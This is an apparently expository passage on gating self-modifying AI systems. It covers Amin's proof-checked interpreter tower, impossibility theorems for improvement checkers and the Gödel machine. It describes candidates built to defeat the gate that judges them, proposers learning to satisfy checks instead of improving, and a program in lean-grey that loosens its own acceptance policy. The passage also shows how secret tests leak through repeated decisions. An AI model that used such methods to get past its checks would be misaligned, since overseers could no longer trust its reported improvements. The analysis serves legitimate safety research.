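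Amin's main example uses a tower of interpreters like Black's. A function called `base-apply` determines what happens when a program applies an operator to inputs. At first, `(+ 1 2)` gives 3 and `(2 3 4)` gives no result, because 2 is not an operator. The proposed change lets a number act as an operator that multiplies itself by its inputs, so that `(2 3 4)` means 2 × 3 × 4. The new version of `base-apply` checks whether the operator is a number. If it is, `base-apply` multiplies. Otherwise, it passes the call to the old version.

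The policy requires a *conservative extension*: the new rule must give the same result as the old one wherever the old one gave a result. If $R$ is the old rule and $R'$ the new one, then

$$R(c) = v \;\Rightarrow\; R'(c) = v \qquad \text{for every call } c \text{ and value } v.$$

Adding multiplication doesn't change the result of any call that used to succeed. Those calls all had operators that were not numbers, and the new version passes all such calls to the old one. Calls such as `(2 3 4)` used to fail, so they have no old result to preserve. *lean-emerald*, Amin's streamlined version of the system, contains this proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

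The second proposed change doubles every numeric result. It would make `(+ 1 2)` give 6, so the condition is false and no proof of it exists.

| Rules in force | `(2 3 4)` | `(+ 1 2)` | Gate's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No result | 3 | |
| With multiplication | 24 | 3 | Accepts |
| With multiplication, then doubling | 48 | 6 | Refuses doubling |

Amin obtained the last row's numbers by running the system with a gate that accepts everything. With the proof-checking gate, the doubling change never takes effect, and the two expressions still give 24 and 3.

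Conservative extension is also transitive. If the second version preserves every result of the first, and the third preserves every result of the second, then the third preserves every result of the first. Amin proved in Lean that this holds for any sequence of changes that the gate accepts. The risk of losing an old result therefore does not compound with each rewrite, unlike the chain of separate 1% risks in Yudkowsky's argument. However, a bug in the checker could affect every rewrite.

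Some code can also still be replaced with equivalent code. In *lean-emerald*, an expression with no reflective operations gives the same result under every gate. For example, `((λx.x) 0)` applies a function that returns its input to 0, so it always gives the same result as `0`. Amin describes a similar proof in *lean-green* as a "defeat of Wand 1998". That seems too strong, because the proof covers only complete programs and three particular contexts, while Wand's definition covers every context. Amin lists the general version as unfinished.

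### Changing the gate

The policy is itself data, stored one level up. A program can change it only if the change passes the gate at the next level. For example, a program that relaxes the rule for changes to the level 1 interpreter has to pass the gate between levels 1 and 2. The policy for that gate is stored at level 2, and changes to it have to pass the gate above. The standard for accepting improvements can therefore change as well, which makes this design recursive in a way that Myreen's compiler is not.

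In *lean-grey*, an earlier version of Amin's tower, this freedom depends on a policy that accepts or rejects changes. In one test, the initial policy rejects every change, so the multiplication rule cannot be added. A program then goes up a level, installs a policy that accepts every change, and adds the rule. Multiplication is harmless, but under the same policy a program can also install a rule that overwrites the basic operations with 0.

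Amin's safety theorem excludes this by assumption. If every policy in the tower, and every available replacement, accepts only conservative extensions, then no program can break conservative extension at any level, however it changes the rules and policies. The assumption needs a proof from outside the tower. *lean-grey* leaves open whether a program inside the tower could prove it, a question that runs into the limits on what a theory can prove about its own reliability. The Lean checker also stays outside the tower. Like Exo's guardian, it is a part that the system cannot rewrite.

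Weaknesses can also arise where the gate connects to the rest of the system. In *lean-green*, Anthropic's model Claude proposes changes as Lean code. Lean has to process that code before the gate can judge it, so a malicious command could take effect first. Amin therefore calls this part a demonstration, not a security boundary. Amin closed another gap that let a proposal install a weaker policy while the system was still evaluating it. The system now locks the policy before evaluation begins.

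### What the proofs leave out

The programs in these proofs are small, and their designers built them to be checked. *lean-emerald* has about 3,600 lines, down from about 19,000 in its predecessor, largely because Amin simplified the substrate. Each level has just two cells that a program can change, one for the rule and one for the policy, instead of a general memory. An engineer who wanted similar guarantees for an existing agent might have to rewrite much of its scaffold first. Language models may make the proofs easier to produce, but someone still has to choose what to prove.

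Conservative extension is useful for protecting old behaviour, but it is a poor definition of improvement. A rule that made `(2 3 4)` give 7 would pass, since the old rule gave no result there. So would one that made every calculation a thousand times slower, because the condition does not cover running time. Many bug fixes, however, would fail. If the chess program has always scored a stalemate as a win, correcting the score changes an old result, so the correction would not pass the gate.

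The condition is even less useful for a neural network's weights. A rule like `base-apply` can be extended because it gives no result for some calls, but a language model produces some output for every prompt it can accept. If that output is always the same for a given prompt, the only conservative extension of the model is one with identical answers. A gate with this policy could accept a faster way of running the network, but never a change that corrects a wrong answer.

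Another policy could allow some answers to change. It might be easy to state for a narrow task. For example, a new sorting routine should return the same items in order and take fewer steps. For a chess engine, "never makes an illegal move" and "wins more games against this fixed opponent" both have exact definitions. But "gives better advice" and "is a better researcher" have no agreed definition that a proof could use, and those are the improvements that a general-purpose AI would most need to recognise. Even with an exact definition, Rice's theorem implies that no automatic check can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour meets that definition.

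## Whether an automatic check can recognise an improvement

Henry Gordon Rice's theorem of 1953 concerns *semantic* properties, which depend only on what a program outputs for each input. "Adds two numbers correctly" is a semantic property, while "has fewer than 100 lines" is a property of the text. Rice proved that if some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property. The explainer *Rice's Theorem* draws the corollary that no fully general procedure can check code for bugs.

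A reply to the forum post *design implement and verify* gives an example, in which $M$ can be any program:

```
add(a, b):
    run M for a steps
    if M has stopped, return a + b - 1
    otherwise, return a + b
```

This program adds correctly on every input exactly when $M$ never stops. A check that could always tell whether any program adds correctly would therefore solve the halting problem. Testing isn't a reliable substitute, because if $M$ stops after a million steps, the program passes every test with `a` below a million.

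The general proof is similar. Suppose a program that runs forever lacks the property, and some program $g$ has it. We write a program that runs $M$ and then does whatever $g$ does. This new program has the property exactly when $M$ stops, so deciding the property would again mean solving the halting problem. If a program that runs forever has the property, the same argument works with a $g$ that lacks it.

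The example came from someone who thought people overuse the theorem. An engineer building a calculator only needs to find one program that adds, not to classify every program that might. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers can also write code so that it is easier to verify.

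*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from a finite set of components with a proven property and combines them only in ways that preserve it. For instance, each layer of an ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of steps, so any finite stack of layers always finishes. The method yields infinitely many programs with the property, none of which needs a separate check.

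This is harder in a self-improving system because the proposer, not the designer, writes each new version, and the gate has to evaluate whatever the proposer produces.

### A candidate that defeats the gate

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, model this situation. The current program is $p$, the proposed replacement is $q$, and $J$ is the true score, which may be impossible to compute. The gate $V$ is a program that always halts, with $V(p,q) = 1$ if it accepts the replacement and 0 if it rejects it. In this notation, the soundness and completeness of a gate mean that, for all $p$ and $q$,

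$$\text{soundness: } V(p,q)=1 \Rightarrow J(q)>J(p), \qquad \text{completeness: } J(q)>J(p) \Rightarrow V(p,q)=1.$$

Their first theorem is that no gate has both, even for a very simple score. Let $J(p)$ be 1 if $p$ stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise.

The proof uses *Kleene's recursion theorem*. Let $f$ be any computable way of turning one program text into another. The theorem guarantees that some program $e$ behaves exactly like $f(e)$. For example, let $f$ turn each text into a program that prints that text. Then some $e$ behaves like a program that prints $e$, so it prints its own text. In effect, a program can always use its own text in a calculation. The proof then goes as follows:

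1. Suppose that a gate $V$ always halts and is both sound and complete. Let $p$ be a program that outputs 0, so that $J(p) = 0$.
2. For any program $e$, let $f(e)$ be the program that computes $V(p,e)$, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts $e$ and 1 if the gate rejects it. Producing $f(e)$ only requires inserting the text of $e$ into a template, so $f$ is computable.
3. By Kleene's theorem, some program $q$ behaves exactly like $f(q)$. It runs the gate on itself, outputs 0 if the gate accepts it, and outputs 1 if the gate rejects it.
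4. If the gate accepts $q$, then $J(q) = 0$. The gate has accepted a program no better than $p$, so it is not sound.
5. If the gate rejects $q$, then $J(q) = 1$. The gate has rejected a real improvement, so it is not complete.

A chess program could do the same by including a copy of the gate and playing well only if that copy rejects the program. The argument works for any score that depends only on a program's outputs and isn't the same for every program. It does not directly cover a score that also rewards speed, since two programs with the same outputs can take different amounts of time.

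Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, once $p$ is fixed, this theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that is bad if accepted and good if rejected. They present it as a formal version of evaluator hacking, in which a proposer learns to satisfy the check instead of making a better program.

### Search, randomness, secrecy and memory

Moser and colleagues' second theorem also rules out a gate that only has to search a list of proposals and return any one that is an improvement, or "none" if the list contains no improvement, without judging every candidate correctly. This holds even if the gate can read the code that generates the list.

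The counterexample is a list whose first entry is a program $q$ and whose other entries are all copies of $p$, which scores 0. When $q$ runs, it computes what the searcher returns for this list, then outputs 0 if the searcher returns $q$ and 1 otherwise. If the searcher returns $q$, then $q$ scores 0 and is no improvement on $p$. If it returns a copy of $p$, that is no improvement either. If it returns "none", it has missed $q$, which scores 1.

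Adding randomness to the gate does not help. Suppose a gate uses coin flips and gives the wrong answer at most a third of the time on any pair of programs. An ordinary program could run the gate on every possible sequence of flips (1,024 runs for ten flips), calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts, and accept if that probability is at least one half. This program would be a sound and complete gate without randomness, which the first theorem rules out.

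Keeping the gate's code secret makes the bad candidate harder to build, but the candidate still exists, so the guarantee is still false. Secrecy also weakens with use, because each decision gives the proposer information. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) describes a hidden test that can be illustrated with ten tasks. The test uses one task, chosen at random and kept the same for every candidate, and each candidate can do only one task, different from the others'. The first candidate passes with probability 1/10. If it fails, the second passes with probability 1/9, and the tenth is certain to pass if the other nine have failed. The system eventually accepts a program that can do only one task in ten, although nobody has seen the test. Drawing a new task for every candidate would keep each one's chance at 1/10, but there would still be a 65% chance that at least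 one of the ten passed.

A gate with a memory can change its behaviour after each decision. But at any moment its memory has fixed contents, and the gate with those contents is an ordinary gate. By the first theorem, some candidate defeats that gate, though the candidate may differ from one moment to the next.

### Checking within a time limit

The guarantee becomes possible again if the gate uses a proxy score that it can always compute. Let $J_T(p)$ be 1 if $p$ outputs 1 within $T$ steps, and 0 otherwise. Moser and colleagues' third theorem also limits the number of proposals to $B$ and the time to generate each one to $T_E$ steps. The searcher scores $p$ by running it for up to $T$ steps. It generates each proposal in turn, skips any that take more than $T_E$ steps to generate, and scores the others the same way. It returns the first proposal that scores higher than $p$, or "none" if none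 does. This procedure always halts, only returns programs with a higher proxy score than $p$, and always finds one if the $B$ proposals include one that can be generated in time.

The self-referential candidate no longer works because it has to run the whole search inside itself. The search includes running candidates for up to $T$ steps, so it takes more than $T$ steps, and the candidate runs out of time and scores 0. The limits can vary between decisions, as long as the gate can calculate them in advance. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids Rice's theorem in the same way, by judging a modified system only on its behaviour within a bounded simulation.

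A finite check can still be too large to carry out. Melo and colleagues note that a network with inputs of $L$ bits has $2^L$ possible inputs. Testing every 64-bit input at a billion per second would take about 585 years. The same problem arises when an agent interacts with its environment. If it can receive any of ten observations at each of twenty steps, an exact calculation of its average reward may have to cover $10^{20}$ histories. In practice, gates therefore use samples, and the third theorem's guarantee covers only the score on that sample.

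### How accepted updates can make a program worse

Even a perfect check of the proxy score can accept a series of harmful updates. Moser and colleagues prove this with a construction that does not involve self-reference. It has ten tasks, numbered 0 to 9, and a benchmark that gives a program one point for each task it completes within the time limit $T$. The true score also counts correct answers that arrive after $T$.

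The original program solves all ten tasks but always takes slightly longer than $T$, so its proxy score is 0. Each update makes the program fast at one slow task but causes it to fail another.

| Accepted updates | Fast successes | Slow successes | Failures | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
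| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates, since each raises the proxy score by one. After the last update, the program has lost half its abilities. Whether this is a real loss depends on the user. A chess player on a strict clock may have no use for a move that comes too late, so for that person the proxy is the true score. But a researcher who wants a proof may be happy to wait overnight.

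Moser and colleagues recommend keeping a short time limit for ordinary decisions and occasionally running the tests with a longer one. The longer tests would expose the loss in this example, as long as the system still has the original program or a record of what it could do. It is an open question how quickly such losses could build up if the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

### Accepting only proven improvements

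Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone, because a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. A more useful gate accepts $q$ only if it comes with a proof that $J(q) > J(p)$, as in the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. Checking a finite proof always ends, and the gate is sound if the theory behind the proofs is sound.

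Such a gate misses infinitely many real improvements. We can show this for the simple score. A program could list every pair $(p,q)$ for which a proof exists by checking all possible proofs, shortest first. Suppose this list contained every real improvement. Let $q$ be a program that outputs 1. Then $q$ improves on $p$ exactly when $J(p) = 0$, so we could find $J(p)$ for any program $p$ by running $p$ and searching the list at the same time. If $J(p) = 1$, then $p$ eventually outputs 1. If $J(p) = 0$, the pair $(p,q)$ eventually appears on the list. This procedure would decide a semantic property of every program, which Rice's theorem rules out. If the list omitted only finitely many improvements, we could add them by hand and reach the same contradiction.

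With this score, the gate misses an improvement only when the old program runs forever and the theory cannot prove that it does. Many users would gladly replace such a program without a proof. The problem is more serious if a program scores 1 only when it answers every possible input correctly. No finite number of runs can then confirm that a new program scores 1, and some correct programs cannot be proved correct in the gate's theory.

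### How far the theorems apply to real systems

Moser and colleagues describe their impossibility results as worst-case limits, which don't rule out self-improvement or a gate that works well on the proposals it actually receives. The construction also fails if the proposer cannot query the gate, see its past decisions or learn to predict it. Keeping the proposer from doing any of these is a severe restriction in practice, since most self-improving agents use the results of earlier attempts to choose the next one.

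Designers could also restrict what the proposer may write, as Melo and colleagues suggest. Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that this will not work for a general AI. Checking one finite system does not show what will be true of the system it becomes. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property that holds now will still hold after the next change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped evolving.

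That conclusion is too broad for systems with a restrictive gate. Amin's tower of interpreters changes its behaviour when it gains multiplication, yet its gate still guarantees every old result. Gumbau Mezquita would reply that such methods always narrow the range of possible changes, slow the check or make the guarantee less exact. How much this matters depends on how many useful changes the restriction excludes, which computability theory does not determine.

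Worst-case theorems also don't show how an imperfect gate would perform on ordinary updates that nobody designed to fool it. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies gates that classify updates as safe or unsafe using measurements that overlap between the two groups. If the measurements follow two bell curves whose averages are one standard deviation apart, and the system may accept an average of one unsafe update in a million steps, the gate can accept at most about 87 of every million safe updates. A verifier that proves safety could accept half of the safe updates and no unsafe ones.

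Scrivens also proves that the expected number of safe updates accepted is finite, even over an endless run, if the permitted error rate at step $n$ falls like $1/n^2$ or any other power of $n$ that keeps the total risk finite. This result has exceptions when the error rate falls more slowly. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the verifier accepted 35.2% of safe updates, but its guarantee relied on an estimate of how sharply the system's behaviour responds to changes in its parameters. A safe update also need not be an improvement, so a system would still need a way to recognise which safe changes are worth making.

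A gate that relies on a person's decision falls outside Moser and colleagues' theorems, because it is not a program that always halts. But the person may not decide any better, since a reviewer with an hour to read a patch can miss a rare failure just as a test suite can. If a computer could simulate the reviewer, the theorems would apply to the simulation, and some candidate would defeat it.

People may still have information that the system lacks. In Lu's example, the correct answer to a task is 0 or 1, depending on a choice someone has made privately. If that person is the only source, a system that must never be wrong has to ask or give no answer. Once it knows the choice, it can do the task without further help. This is a reason for people to specify the goal, but not necessarily to approve every update.

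### Finding more solutions and being able to do more

Moser and colleagues measure improvement with one score, but a score can rise for different reasons. A coding agent may solve more problems because it has become better at finding solutions that were always open to it, or because its new version can produce solutions that the old one could not. Lu's framework separates these cases. A system's *native reach* is the set of tasks for which some solution would pass its final check under the default settings. Its *closure frontier* is the larger set for which some solution would pass under any settings the system allows, such as extra memory or wider editing permissions. Neither set depends on how often the system finds a solution.

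Lu tested the distinction on small programs that take eight true-or-false inputs and combine them in pairs, like a knockout tournament, until one value is left. Each of the seven steps is AND, OR or XOR (true if exactly one input is true), so there are $3^7 = 2{,}187$ possible programs. The task is to find the one that matches a hidden table of correct outputs.

Trying the programs one by one took an average of 1,094 calls to the checker. A second method, which stored every input on which an earlier candidate had failed and skipped any candidate that would fail on one of them, averaged 10.42 calls. Both methods can solve the same 2,187 tasks, so the improvement in search left the closure frontier unchanged. The saving in running time would be smaller than these figures suggest, because they exclude the work of deciding which candidates to skip.

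Changing the permissions did move the frontier. Consider a smaller version with four inputs in which the agent can edit the first two steps, but the final step is always AND. Suppose the target is

$$(v_1 \text{ AND } v_2) \text{ OR } (v_3 \text{ AND } v_4).$$

If the first two inputs are 1 and the last two are 0, the correct output is 1. But AND, OR and XOR all turn two 0s into a 0, so the final AND always receives a 0 and returns 0. No program the agent could write under the old permissions is therefore correct. Once the agent may edit the final step, it can change it to OR and solve the task. Establishing this difference takes a proof that covers every program the old version could have written, so a higher benchmark score would not have been enough.

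These comparisons require a checker that never accepts a wrong solution. Lu's checker meets that standard by testing every combination of inputs, which is feasible for eight true-or-false inputs but not for most software. The experiment also used fixed search procedures instead of a language model, so it illustrates the distinction but doesn't show how often learned systems extend their frontier.

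Lu treats the reliable selection of a successor as a separate problem. The proposed method runs the old and new versions on $m$ fresh tasks and records the difference in score on each, from −1 to 1. The gate accepts the new version only if the average difference exceeds

$$\tau + b + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the smallest gain worth having, $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of a wrong acceptance, and $b$ allows for the tests favouring the new version more than real use would. With 16 tasks, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\tau = b = 0$, the threshold is 0.61. If every task is a win for one version or the other, the new version must win at least 13 of the 16. Over a series of decisions, the probability of at least one wrong acceptance is no more than the sum of the $\delta$ values. Ten decisions with $\delta = 0.005$ each therefore have a total risk of at most 5%, provided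 that the tests are fresh each time and $b$ is large enough.

In the ten-task example, each update raises the proxy score by 0.1 per task and lowers the true score by 0.1. With an allowance of $b = 0.2$, the gate would reject all five updates, however many tests it ran. But with $b = 0$ and enough tests, it would almost certainly accept them, because more tests under the same time limit only confirm the misleading gain. So $b$ has to be estimated from something else, such as occasional tests with a longer time limit. This may be harder when agents write their own tests, because experiments in 2026 found such tests unreliable.

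## The Gödel machine: rewriting only after a proof

The Gödel machine is the best-known design for an AI that must have a proof before every rewrite. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that can change any of its own software, including the part that looks for changes, once it has proved that the change will raise its expected future reward. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. Amin's gate requires a proof that a change preserves old results, whereas the Gödel machine requires a proof that the change is worth making.

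### How the machine works

The machine alternates between two programs. The *solver* does the useful work, such as controlling a robot, and can be any existing program. The *searcher* writes candidate rewrites, each called a `switchprog`, and looks for proofs about them. It starts with the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability, and with axioms about its own situation:

- **Hardware:** how each instruction changes the machine's memory.
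- **Rewards:** which inputs count as reward, and what each instruction or output costs.
- **Environment:** how the world may respond to the machine's outputs. This can be as weak as "the world follows some computable probability distribution".
- **Initial program:** the full text of the starting software, including the searcher and these axioms.
- **Utility:** how the rewards combine into a single number.

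By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can contain its own full description without circularity.

The searcher works by trying out *proof techniques*, which are short programs that generate proofs. A technique can add a line to a proof only through a few fixed instructions. For example, one instruction copies in an axiom, and another applies a rule of logic to earlier lines. An invalid line can never get in, so the finished proof needs no separate check. A rewrite happens as follows:

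1. The searcher runs a proof technique for a limited number of steps.
2. The technique writes a `switchprog` and builds a proof line by line.
3. The technique calls a routine named `check`, which tests whether the last line is a *target theorem*. This is a statement that running the current `switchprog` at a particular future time $t_1$ is better than not running it.
4. If it is, and enough time remains before $t_1$, `check` changes a stored bit called `switchbit` from 0 to 1. It waits until $t_1$ has passed and then runs `switchprog`.
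5. `switchprog` can overwrite any of the software, including the solver, the searcher and `check` itself.

In the terms used for other systems, the searcher is the proposer and `check` is the gate. Exo's guardian and Amin's proof checker cannot be changed by the systems they protect, but in a Gödel machine only the hardware and a few parts of memory that the hardware controls, such as the clock, are permanently fixed.

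### The target theorem

Let $s$ be the entire contents of the machine's memory, $Env$ the state of the world, $r(\tau)$ the reward at step $\tau$ and $T$ the last step of the machine's life. A typical utility function is the expected sum of all rewards from the current step $t$ onwards:

$$u(s, Env) = E\left[\,\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\ \Big|\ s, Env\right].$$

The target theorem then compares two versions of the same moment, which differ in one bit:

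$$u\big(s(t_1)\text{ with switchbit}=1,\ Env(t_1)\big) \;>\; u\big(s(t_1)\text{ with switchbit}=0,\ Env(t_1)\big).$$

On the left, the machine runs `switchprog` at time $t_1$. On the right, it leaves its program as it is and carries on.

A program's memory changes while the program reasons about it. The hardware axioms treat code as part of memory, as the logics for self-modifying machine code do, so the searcher can in principle work out later states from the first one. It can also read part of the memory directly with the instruction `state2theorem`, which adds the result to the proof, labelled with the time. In Schmidhuber's example, a call at step 7,770,000 produces a theorem about step 7,775,555, because the preliminary checks and reading the clock take 5,555 steps.

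Some values are impossible to read this way. For instance, the counter that points to the current instruction changes many times while a routine tries to read it. `state2theorem` therefore tests whether reading a value could change it, and does nothing if it could. Sometimes the searcher can deduce such a value from the code instead.

The target theorem refers to a future time because a proof about the present would be out of date before the machine could act on it. The proof search also takes time that the solver could have used to earn rewards. The utility function already accounts for this loss, because it adds up the rewards that the machine receives before $T$.

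The comparison also starts from the machine's real memory at $t_1$, including unfinished calls and old data. If a rewrite would leave an old `bar` calling a new `foo`, the resulting crash lowers the utility of switching. The target theorem therefore covers the dangers of live updates, but the searcher has to prove more.

### Why waiting already counts later rewrites

The Global Optimality Theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent and that the utility function can be written in the formal notation. Under these assumptions, running a `switchprog` that has passed the check has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one. The machine therefore does not miss a larger improvement by taking the first small one it can prove.

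The proof is short. If `switchbit` stays at 0, the machine keeps its current program, which continues searching and would install any rewrite it could prove to be better. The utility of keeping the program therefore includes the value of those later rewrites, so a proof that switching now is better than keeping the program also proves that it is better than waiting for them.

Suppose a machine has 1,000 hours left and earns 10 points an hour. Rewrite A would raise that rate to 20. If the machine keeps its searcher, it will eventually find rewrite B, which would raise it to 30.

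| Situation | Install A now | Leave the program as it is | Is the target theorem for A true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deletes the searcher, and B is 100 hours away | 20,000 | 28,000 | No |
| A keeps the searcher, and B is 100 hours away | 29,000 | 28,000 | Yes |
| A deletes the searcher, and B is 600 hours away | 20,000 | 18,000 | Yes |

In the last case, A is "globally optimal" even though B is a much better program, because the initial searcher would take too long to find B. With a faster searcher, the same rewrite would be a mistake. So the theorem guarantees only that the rewrite is a better choice than continuing with this particular searcher, not that it produces the best possible program.

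The result also holds only relative to the utility function and the axioms. Schmidhuber assumes the axioms are consistent, but the conclusion needs them to be sound, because consistent axioms can still be false.

The target theorem also accounts for a rewrite's effect on later rewrites. If a rewrite damages the proof searcher, the rewards lost from later rewrites count against it. The machine therefore needs no separate method for judging improvements to the searcher. But it has to reason about what its later proofs will establish, and Löb's theorem may obstruct this reasoning.

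Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed version, in which the machine makes a change once it has proved that the change will not make things worse. The target theorem differs only in using $\ge$ instead of $>$.

### Replacing a slow subroutine

Suppose the solver earns one point for each job it finishes. Each job takes 2,000 steps, 1,000 of them in a sorting routine. The searcher writes a routine that does the same sorting in 500 steps but would take 10,000 steps to install. If the solver has 10 million steps left, it can finish 5,000 jobs with the old routine or 6,660 with the new one.

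The machine doesn't have to calculate these totals. For a similar case, in which a rewrite doubles the speed of part of the searcher, Schmidhuber points out that the proof only has to establish which utility is higher. Even so, the machine would have to prove roughly the following:

- The new routine gives the same output as the old one for every list the solver may need to sort.
- It takes no more than 500 steps on this hardware.
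- No call to the old routine is unfinished at $t_1$, or `switchprog` deals with it correctly.
- The installation changes only the intended part of memory, takes at most 10,000 steps, and lets the solver and searcher continue.
- Enough time remains. With 30,000 steps left, the machine would finish 15 jobs with the old routine but only 13 with the new one.
- The environment is likely enough to keep supplying jobs and paying for them.
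- Switching does not cost the machine more valuable rewrites that it would otherwise have found.

Ordinary program verification could establish the first few of these points. The one about future jobs depends on the environment, and the last depends on the searcher. Since proof techniques can read the program's text, replacing the sorting routine may change which rewrites the searcher finds later, even if both routines give identical outputs. The proof has to show that any loss from this effect is smaller than the gain of 1,660 jobs.

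Simple environments allow much shorter proofs. Schmidhuber imagines a solver that begins with a very long set-up phase, though pressing a lever always brings the highest reward. The solver could need only a few lines to prove that it should skip the set-up and press the lever. He also expects limited rewrites to be easier to justify than complete ones. For example, if an agent has an empty fridge at 8 pm and the shops close at 8:30, it may be able to prove that it should leave now before it has worked out the best route.

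### Objections and replies

**Unprovable improvements.** A Gödel machine makes no improvement that it cannot prove, and a requirement of this kind rules out infinitely many improvements. Schmidhuber replies that people could not do much in those cases either. He adds that Rice's theorem concerns functions with infinitely many inputs, while a machine with a limited life meets only a limited number of events. Still, he lists the theorem among the sources of the machine's limits in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (2009).

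The comparison with people is unconvincing, because engineers often adopt changes without a proof. If a new chess program wins 900 of 1,000 games against the old one, most people would switch. But a Gödel machine could use this evidence too. `state2theorem` can record the 900 wins, and the machine may then be able to prove from the axioms of probability that switching has the higher expected reward. The proof would also need an axiom that connects past games to future ones, such as one stating that the opponents will be similar.

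It is difficult to prove anything about expected reward. Schmidhuber replies that researchers have already proved many results about learning methods in random environments. But most of those results cover one method under convenient assumptions, which is much less than a Gödel machine must prove about the total future reward of a whole computer system. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) observes that work in this tradition leaves open how well an agent will generalise from its data after it modifies itself. A target theorem about a learning system would have to settle that as well.

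A false assumption about the world can do more damage in a Gödel machine than in an ordinary program. Suppose the axioms state that a temperature sensor never reads above 100, and then it reads 101. `state2theorem` adds the reading to the proof, which now contains a contradiction. The machine could then prove the target theorem for any rewrite.

Probabilistic axioms avoid this problem. If the machine has proved only that a reading above 100 has a probability of 0.1%, a reading of 101 causes no contradiction. Schmidhuber considers a probabilistic version the most realistic, since physical hardware makes errors too. But the probabilities can also be wrong, and weaker axioms support fewer proofs. If the axioms allow every computable environment, they include some in which using the faster sorting routine reduces the machine's reward. The machine can dismiss these environments only if its axioms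 assign them a low enough probability.

The Gödel machine's initial searcher looks for a proof by trying different proof techniques, giving each a share of the time that depends on its length. If there are ten possible instructions, a technique of 30 instructions gets a share of $10^{-30}$. If that technique needs a million steps on its own, the searcher would take about $10^{36}$ steps to find and run it. Schmidhuber proves that this factor of $10^{30}$ does not grow with the difficulty of the problem. The search is therefore "optimal" if constant factors are ignored, but a constant this large makes it impractical on a real machine.

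The machine may later speed up its searcher or reuse techniques that worked before, but the initial search must still find the first rewrite. Critics object that automated proof is hard, and Schmidhuber replies that important results such as the four-colour theorem already rely on it and that people face the same limits. His reply is stronger now than it was in 2003, because a language model that writes proofs for a checker, as in Amin's system, is a far better searcher than one that tries techniques in order of length. Even with a better searcher, the machine still needs good axioms about the environment.

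### Attempts to build one

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011), in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, found three problems when they tried to turn the design into working code. A utility function based on clock time was awkward to program, the target theorem did not state how `switchbit` and `switchprog` were related, and it was unclear how the memory should represent things such as the environment and the machine's lifetime. They solved these problems with *continuations*, which are explicit descriptions of what a program will do next. The revised target theorem compares two of them:

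```
{ wait until time t; run switchprog }
{ carry on with the solver and searcher }
```

The machine evaluates both continuations with its present utility function. It can look for a proof by generating theorems, as in the original design. Or it can draft a rewrite, perhaps using a compiler optimisation, and run both continuations on a copy of its memory until it can tell which is better or time $t$ has passed.

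A searcher added to an existing solver might take half the processing time, and the machine gains nothing from it until the first useful rewrite. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber describe adding the searcher as "always harmless" because a computer twice as fast would make up for the lost time. But that faster computer could have run the solver alone at double speed.

Two years later, Steunebrink described his progress in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. He said he had built a programming system called Sleight, in which running code can read and change its own source, its variables and its list of unfinished calls. Sleight divides its work into tiny blocks, which gives a program about 50 million chances per second to stop and inspect itself. A program can cripple itself by changing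 itself, but it can't crash the virtual machine it runs on.

Steunebrink considered self-inspection solved, but he was still working on a description of Sleight's rules that a program running in it could reason about. He also did not know how well existing theorem provers would handle live code that included the prover itself. The project had produced an environment for running a Gödel machine, but no such machine had yet proved and installed an improvement. Steunebrink was "not too optimistic" about starting such a program and waiting for results. He told MIRI that people might have to raise an AI more like a child, with regular tests and corrections.

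### Statistical evidence instead of a proof

Some recent work keeps the proof requirement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* adapts a theoretical scheme for self-improving language models to meet the conditions of the Global Optimality Theorem. The adapted scheme's axioms and utility function are read-only, whereas the original Gödel machine may change them if it proves that the change is useful.

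Other researchers replace the proof with a statistical test. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, accept a rewrite if fresh tests provide strong enough evidence that it scores higher than the current version. The $k$-th test has a probability of at most $\alpha_k$ of accepting a change that is not an improvement. As in Lu's method, the sum of these probabilities limits the total risk of a wrong acceptance, in this case to $\delta$. One suitable choice is

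$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, this allows an error probability of 2.5% on the first test, 0.83% on the second and 0.045% on the tenth.

This guarantee is much weaker than the original Gödel machine's. It covers a score on a specified set of tests, not all future reward, and it does not compare a rewrite with others the system might find later. The system also cannot rewrite the gate, the test data or the record of how much risk it has used. Wu and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and argue that the original machine's difficulty lies in obtaining a model and a proof for a complex learning system, not in uncertainty itself.

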